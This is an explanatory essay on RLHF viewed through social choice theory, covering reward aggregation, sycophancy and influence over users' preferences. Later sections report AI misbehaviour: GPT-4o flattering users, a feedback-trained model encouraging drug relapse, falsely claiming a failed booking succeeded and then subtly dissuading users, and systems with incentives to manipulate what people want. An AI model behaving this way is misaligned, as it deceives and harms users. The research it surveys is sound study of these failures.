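Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives low-income students of information they need to work out how to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income hidden context,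 meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity and her interpretation of the instructions are also hidden context.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, an output's average win rate against the others. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each output any score.

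The proof is short. The loss is lowest when each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Here *z* is a randomly drawn rival to output *y*. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so an output with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

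For example, let A and B be two different answers to a question, and let C be a copy of B with a typo. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If they always choose accordingly, the results are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
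| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82%. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 70%, as the equation requires.

Without C in the data, A would score 0.4 above B, so adding a defective copy of B has changed which answer the policy will learn to give. This matters for RLHF because language models produce many slight variants of the same answer, and the number of variants is weak evidence of what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

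Replacing the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model can also change the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this. The procedure then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first again. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities when only one person labels each pair. The "majority" for each pair is then a single annotator, though.

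B is a defensible choice here, because no annotator ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Borda count tends to favour such compromises, and critics have long complained that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer might reasonably want either kind of answer from a chatbot, but which kind she gets depends on how she happened to prepare the data.

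Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer the typo-ridden C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Paid annotators working through scattered prompts have little to gain from this, but an organised group of users with access to a feedback button might have more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed defence, a learning method called Median-of-MLEs that is approximately proof against such strategies.

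Real reward models can't score each output independently, because one set of parameters has to score every text. As a result, they can violate even the weakest requirement on a voting rule, that an output everyone prefers should score higher. Halpern and colleagues prove this for reward models that add up fixed features of a text with learned weights. Training may get a unanimous comparison wrong because doing so improves the fit on the many comparisons that involve other features. The proof doesn't show that this happens often. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found in 2026 that reweighting the loss can prevent it.

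### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

Pooling does not distort the ranking when disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, pooled scores rank outputs by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Opinion about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because it varies far more than opinion about, say, the layout of a reply.

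They also show that an output's Borda count equals the average, over people, of the share of outputs that each person values less. Each person's utilities therefore affect the Borda count only through her ranking. Extreme likes and dislikes usually lose weight, which hurts the low-income students but also stops a small group with very strong preferences from dictating the outcome.

A better algorithm can't fully solve the problem. A's 53% win rate in the first example could also come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.1. Average utility would then favour A, but the pooled comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only pooled comparisons, however many, can always recover the order of average utility.

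The comparisons hide the mix of annotators for the same reason. If A and B each win half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the annotators may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices can't identify the types of annotator and that developers need rankings of three or more outputs. But Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types.

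A second comparison helps because it shows which choices go together. If the developer asks each annotator about two similar pairs, indifferent annotators will give matching answers about half the time, while annotators with strong views will nearly always do so. A ranking of three outputs gives the same kind of information because it also links several choices to one person. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another clue to how strongly people feel.

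The second comparison helps only if the training method tracks who made it. The standard loss would pool both answers and lose the information that they came from the same annotator. Keeping that information requires only an anonymous ID for each annotator, but inferring types from it requires a model of how the types differ, and that model could also be wrong.

### How far the average can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) asks how much average utility developers can lose by relying on comparisons. It describes the usual reward model as serving a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but may not match any real user's. An alignment method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the best achievable average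 utility.

In their model, each user gives each output a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the logistic formula with a consistency parameter, λ in the notation used here. If each user makes one comparison, then for every method there is some population on which its distortion is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

This comes to 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.5 at λ = 5 and 5 at λ = 10.

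An example comes close to the limit for λ = 5. Ten users value A at 0.04 and B at 0, and an eleventh values B at 1 and A at 0. The ten choose A just 55% of the time because they only slightly prefer it, while the eleventh almost always chooses B. A still wins 50.05% of the pooled comparisons, so a policy that only maximises the fitted reward always produces A. Total utility is then 0.4, whereas producing B would give 1.

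More consistent users make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. When people choose erratically, their choice probabilities stay near the middle of the logistic curve, which is almost straight there, so win rates closely follow average utility.

Nash learning trains a policy to do well in direct comparisons with any rival policy. For large λ, its worst-case distortion is about λ/2, the lowest possible. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF has a worst-case distortion between about λ and a multiple of λ². With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in λ, while Nash learning's stays at about λ/2. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

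These figures describe populations chosen to make each method perform badly, so they don't measure how much utility a real chatbot's users lose. The exponential result may also overstate how badly RLHF performs in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reanalyses RLHF with clipped rewards and examines what happens when the training comparisons come from a different distribution than the starting model's own outputs. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The lower bound for all methods is harder to avoid, since it comes from information missing from the comparisons.

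### Learning a distribution of rewards

If one number hides disagreement, the reward model could report a range. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the network gives each output a distribution of possible scores. One version predicts an average μ and a spread s for each output and assumes a bell curve, so that

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

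where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it need not shrink as the developer collects more data.

The researchers tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. They then checked whether each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The last two rows use the version with fixed scores.

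| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model rates each reply by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. A reply that is helpful but dangerous has a wide distribution, so it gets a low rating. Without this caution, the model that learned distributions picked harmful replies more often than the single-score model did.

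The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. In the bell-curve version, the text of a reply explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that annotators are answering different questions.

The distribution doesn't show who disagrees. The formula treats the two outputs' scores as independent draws, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. It can't show how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who need it, either. Caution is also a value judgement. It is sensible for jailbreaks, but it would penalize a poem that half of readers love and half hate as much as it would a dangerous reply.

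### Three reasons to listen to an annotator

Whether a voting rule is suitable depends on why annotators have a vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority, deciding how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

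Suppose a user asks for a quick way to lose weight, and the assistant suggests eating 1,000 calories a day. Of 100 annotators, 60 call the reply harmful and 40 don't. The table applies Coyne's roles to this case and splits evidence into its two kinds.

| Role | Who judges | What they answer | What the 60–40 split means | How the votes combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who usually agree with the designers | Does this reply break company policy? | Some people misread the policy, or it is unclear | One majority label, which the designers may overrule |
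| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge, such as dietitians | Given what you know, is this reply likely to injure someone? | The judges are unsure or some are mistaken | Usually one majority label |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Would most people here find this reply harmful? | The community is divided | The 60% itself is the result |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be able to give this reply? | People want different rules | A rule that the developer can defend as fair, often a majority vote |

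Condorcet's jury theorem supports using the majority label for questions of fact. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem fails if the judges share a blind spot. Someone who has had an eating disorder may see a danger in the diet plan that most annotators miss. Coyne therefore argues that evidence about harm requires a diverse group, though it needn't match the population's proportions. Using the majority label defeats the purpose of recruiting that person, because it discards her judgment when she is the only one who notices the danger.

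If annotators have authority, their votes count because of whom they represent, even if they are wrong about a factual question such as calories. Coyne compares annotators with this authority to a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers. One objection is that annotators have no real power, because the designers write the questions and can dismiss them from the job. Coyne replies that organisations do sometimes delegate authority, as governments do when they create independent agencies. This shows that a developer could give annotators authority, but it hasn't done so if it keeps the right to discard their answers.

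Existing systems use all three roles. The InstructGPT team wrote that it was "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and favoured applicants whose labels agreed with the researchers' at least 75% of the time. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. In "jury learning", also from 2022, the developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions, which is closer to authority.

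Annotators may fail in one role if a developer mixes it with another. A developer can't learn what a community thinks if she dismisses the annotators who disagree with her, and high agreement between annotators doesn't indicate quality if they are there to represent different views. Coyne's most serious worry is that a company might advertise its annotators as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the results. The company would then seem to share responsibility for any harm, though the responsibility would still be its own.

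Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for separate questions. Designers could settle matters of tone, experts could judge medical doses, and a representative body could decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. The diet plan would need at least two of these pipelines, because it raises a factual question about how often such a diet injures people and a non-factual one about how much risk an assistant may take with strangers. Coyne admits that the developer would still have to weigh the answers against each other. Someone would also have to decide whose judgement should set the weights.

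### One reward or several

A single pooled reward has practical advantages. The developer trains and tests one product, and every comparison helps to train it. Everyone who asks the same question gets an answer from the same policy, which makes it easier to hold the developer to account. Some questions also need a shared standard. If a user asks for help poisoning someone, the reward used to train the policy shouldn't be fitted to that user's preferences.

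Some of the disagreement also disappears when the prompt gives more context, without any change to the reward model. If a student includes her family's income in the prompt, a single reward can favour mentioning the Pell Grant to her and leaving it out for others. The same is true of a customer who says his goldfish poem is for a toddler. But people don't always know which facts matter, and they may not want to disclose them.

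Where the disagreement remains, developers can train several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by their choices and fit a reward to each group. Another method looks for a small set of rewards that together match the population's choices, without grouping annotators. The system can then show several answers, draft a compromise, or choose the policy that best suits the user. Other methods fit a reward to each user. No single user supplies enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so these methods learn a few common components from everyone and estimate each user's mixture of them from a handful of choices.

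This would plainly help with taste in poetry. The case is weaker for politics or health, where a system that learns what each user likes to hear could narrow what she reads and confirm what she already believes. Halpern and colleagues note that such risks have led to calls for limits on personalisation. People within a group also disagree, so a group-specific reward is still the outcome of a vote, only among fewer people.

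Pooled and personal rewards both start from choices that people make separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt draw on philosophers such as Helen Longino, who argue that groups produce reliable knowledge through interaction, as people compare their views and find each other's blind spots. On this account, no single annotator has to be balanced, because balance can come from different perspectives interacting. Standard RLHF collects different perspectives but gives annotators no chance to interact. A dietitian and a former patient who both rate the diet plan never hear each other's reasons, and a personal reward model for each of them wouldn't change that.

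A defender of RLHF can answer that annotators could talk before they label. A panel could discuss the diet plan and agree on a label, and Halpern and colleagues point to AI systems that already help groups deliberate and find common ground. Discussion takes much longer than a quick comparison, so it would probably suit a few hundred disputed cases better than many thousands of ordinary ones. It would also change what the label means, because a panel can settle on a rule that none of its members favoured at the start, such as giving the plan only after asking about the user's health. If none of the original options asked about health first, no way of counting the members' earlier choices would have produced that rule.

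## What training against modelled preferences does

Training uses a reward model's scores to change what the policy writes, so a small error about people's preferences can cause a large change in behaviour. The size of the change depends heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The same error would do little harm if developers only used the reward model to describe people's preferences.

### How a small bias grows

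RLHF's usual objective, *J*(π), is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy π\* multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), then divides by *Z(x)* so that the results add up to one. Substituting DPO's expression for the reward into the objective shows why this policy is best:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

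The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that he thinks it does, which is wrong. The starting model agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him the other 80%. Annotators who compare the two kinds of answer pick the agreeing one 55% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.2 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β), which is the annotators' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β.

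| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Although the annotators were almost evenly divided, a policy trained with a weak penalty nearly always endorses the mistake. The same arithmetic can also help the user. If annotators instead pick the agreeing answer 45% of the time, training at β = 0.1 lowers agreement from 20% to 3%. A developer who strengthens the penalty to be safe therefore limits the good changes as well as the bad ones.

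### When RLHF makes a model more sycophantic

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study one form of it, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They prove that training increases such agreement exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model produces it. When β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the condition reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average reward than correcting ones.

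They then trace the gap in average reward back to the preference data. The comparisons that matter are those between an agreeing answer *y₁* and a correcting answer *y₀*, and the bias in them is

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices exactly, *B* equals the gap in average reward, so gentle training increases sycophancy whenever *B* is positive. If the model fits imperfectly, the increase is guaranteed only when *B* exceeds a margin that grows with the model's error.

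*B* averages log-odds, not win rates, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5%, which contain dangerous advice, win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers win 57% of comparisons overall, but *B* is about −0.08, so very gentle training makes the model agree less. At β = 1, however, training nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and raises the share of ordinary agreeing ones, so total agreement rises from 20% to 26%. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with the reverse pattern, in which gentle training increases agreement and strong training reduces it by favouring a few outstanding corrections.

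The effect also depends on the starting model's confidence. If that model agrees with the muscle claim only 0.1% of the time, training raises the figure to 0.7% at β = 0.1 and to 5% at β = 0.05. A confident model can therefore still shift noticeably, but it takes a lower β.

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Or annotators may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, which would be a reason against using customers as annotators. In either case, the bias needn't favour one side of a debate, since annotators could reward agreement with both believers and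 sceptics.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues experimented with factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored them. The answers written for accuracy had the higher average score on most prompts, but those written to support the user did on roughly 30 to 40%.

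Next, a different model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers per prompt, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. They also found that one public model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

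The selection test is nearly circular, because the same reward model scores sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It still shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. But the researchers didn't measure annotators' choices, so the link from biased annotators to biased rewards rests on the proof. They also acknowledge that the supportive answers may have differed in style, for example by sounding more encouraging, and they didn't control for length. One of their published prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so it contains no mistake to correct.

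### A penalty for agreement

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big]}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, a penalty of λ = 0.2 exactly cancels the annotators' bias and keeps agreement at 20% for every value of β. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty therefore stops sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper suggests one shared penalty that holds average agreement steady.

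They leave the experiment to future work. As evidence, they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when picking the best of several answers. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. The developer also needs software that detects agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that software's errors. She must also know which users are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would also penalise the model for agreeing with people who are right.

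### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

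The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Such a shift can reverse a model's behaviour without any change in the KL penalty. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than corrections, while users' ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, agreement loses by 0.14. If they make up half, it wins by 0.1. At β = 0.1, a model that started at 20% agreement would end at 6% in the first case and 40% in the second. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

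Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' response. That response was a poor check on the new reward because both were based on users' immediate reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and has a section against sycophancy.

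The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead the developer of a product that 500 million people used each week. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company didn't report tests that separated the effects of these changes.

### When the person changes too

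In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement released a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery may also change what a user wants. After months of praise for his business ideas, he may come to want an assistant that never doubts them, and he would then give high ratings to an update that satisfied this wish.

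Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. The world is in some state *s*, and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything that affects his evaluations, such as his preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's action *a* can change both:

$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\qquad \text{reward}=R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

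Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by the person's current preferences and bad by his later ones. The instruction "maximise reward" is therefore incomplete until the developer decides which θ's reward function to use.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0 and each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, two steps of exposure total 0 and ten total 800, so a system that plans far enough ahead will convert him.

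Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone isn't always enough to distinguish good influence from bad. It seems obvious that the original Bob should decide in his case, but the same numbers could describe a patient who dreads physiotherapy until the first session and is glad of every later one.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

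| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in his first preferences or make him miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | Can't help him improve on that development, and can still influence him badly |
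| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves his development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of him the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push him away from that version |
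| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to manipulate Bob. A single step is enough to create that incentive, because Bob judges the step after it has changed him. Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he already believes in them, it keeps him a believer and pulls him back whenever he wavers.

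Optimizing a person's initial reward can also change that person. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write and then keeps him writing, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF for language models most resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have influenced them. It also resembles myopic reward, since each reply is a whole episode. These comparisons are loose. An annotator who reads one reply to a stranger's question has little time to change, so the worry about lasting change applies more to systems that learn from their own users over many conversations.

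The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function and how it changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even with perfect information. But one step in Bob's case is still doubtful, because adding −100 from one Bob to +100 from another assumes that the two share a scale, as averaging annotators' utilities does.

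### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that a system in regular use will influence what people want, and propose treating how preferences form as a target of alignment. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and as partly created by the tools people use. Their model therefore separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen presents options. Designers remain responsible for the interaction design.

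The system would still try to improve a person's wellbeing, but within limits on how it changes him. It shouldn't set his urges against his deeper commitments, or leave him with a result he later rejects. It shouldn't increase the factual errors on which his preferences depend. When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open. It should also stay within a budget for influence:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

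Here Δ_t is the distance between his expected preferences at time *t* and what they would have been under some baseline. For an educational system, the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no system.

Several limits are necessary because each has gaps. A converted Bob would approve of his conversion, so asking whether he later rejects it has the same fault as final reward. The rule about factual errors would protect him, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, but it would not protect someone whose taste in music or moral outlook had changed. The budget adds up the distance at every step, so even a small lasting change will eventually exceed it, including a love of reading that the person is grateful for. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far Bob may be from the baseline at any time.

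They present the proposal as a sketch and haven't built or tested a system that follows it. They leave open how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction so often. Their approach allows more useful influence than ParetoUD does by leaving more of the value judgements to developers.

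### Reducing the incentive to influence people

The simplest defence is a short planning horizon. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, because the reward comes later. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if a person's changed self gives sufficiently higher average rewards, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to change him. But a system with a short horizon also fails to account for delayed harms, such as the loss of readers' trust after clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might reduce flattery but would also reward a system for making users easier to satisfy.

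*MONA* (2025) proposes training a system to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system earns nothing extra when a long plan succeeds, so it has no reason to pursue one that the overseer doesn't understand. It can still exploit the overseer's mistakes about a single step, which the paper treats as the easier problem.

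However, training on single steps can still do a lot of damage. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and the model gave a single reply. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training over up to ten steps didn't make the harm significantly worse, but this training was too unstable to show whether long horizons are safe.

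The evidence for penalties is mixed. In the formula, the KL penalty limits amplification but also limits improvement, and one encouraging experiment supports the agreement penalty. Williams and colleagues tried a related remedy, mixing examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though the model's scores on standard safety tests improved.

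Better-informed judges helped more. The researchers used a second language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In a flight-booking task, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped most of this lying but led the model to a subtler deception, in which it talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

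The researchers simulated all these users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training does if such people exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators have an advantage, because the model usually knows nothing about the one who will judge it and so can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

The GPT-4o episode offers some evidence from real people. The expert testers knew the Model Spec well and spent far longer with the model than it takes to give a thumbs-up, and some of them noticed a problem that the ratings did not reveal. OpenAI has since committed to letting such judgements block a release even when users' ratings look good.

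## Preferences, values and social norms

A user who gives a reply a thumbs-up reports that he liked it, whereas an expert tester can judge whether an assistant ought to have written it. Much of the philosophical criticism of RLHF is about the difference between these two judgements. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "preferentism" for the view that preferences adequately represent human values and are what AI should be aligned to.

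They divide it into four claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Few researchers would defend all four views in this form, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call them a cluster rather than a theory. But they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four, and they argue against each view.

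### What a bare preference leaves out

In RLHF, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the premise that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and conclude that someone who knows only the ordering can't tell how it will extend to new cases.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for feedback on the first chapter of his novel, and two annotators both prefer a short, blunt reply to a long, gushing one. One annotator values honesty and the other values brevity. They will disagree when shown a short, insincere compliment and a long, honest critique. If the honest reply was shorter in every earlier pair, a reward for honesty and a reward for brevity would fit the data equally well.

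Philosophers call "honest" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates, and "better" a thin one because it only evaluates. When a rater prefers a response because it is more honest, the comparison records only that the rater judged it better.

The obvious remedy is to collect pairs in which one response is more honest and the other is shorter, so that the reward model can learn how much weight to give each feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that values are more complicated than features. A reader has to compare a research paper with the rest of its field to judge whether it is novel, and has to work out what the user was trying to do to judge whether a reply is helpful. This is a good objection to a short list of hand-made features, but it is weaker against a reward model built from a language model, since they also think that language models may have learned rough versions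 of many such concepts from text. The argument seems strongest when applied to the preference data, because labels that record only which response was preferred don't show which concept decided the choice.

In their own model of choice, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the evaluations where she can, and then decides. A developer could imitate this by training separate reward models for honesty and brevity, then weighting them differently in different contexts. This would keep the two values apart, but the developer would need to know in advance which values to separate.

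### A hard choice

The second stage allows for values that a person can't combine. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where he is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may find neither option better. The philosopher Ruth Chang, on whose work they draw, argues that the two needn't be equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one would settle the matter, but a modest grant to stay may well leave him as torn as before. Values that have no common scale are called incommensurable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a preferential gap.

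No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If he has no preference between staying and leaving, the function must give both the same number. The grant raises the number for staying, so the function ranks staying with the grant above leaving, even though he doesn't prefer it.

A range of weights can represent him better. For example, he might score each option from 0 to 10 on freedom and on security, and consider any weight on freedom between 40% and 60% reasonable.

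| Option | Freedom | Security | Total if freedom counts for 40% | Total if freedom counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Stay with the grant | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Leave | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

He prefers one option to another only if its total is higher at every reasonable weight. He therefore prefers staying with the grant to staying without it, but has no preference between leaving and either of those options.

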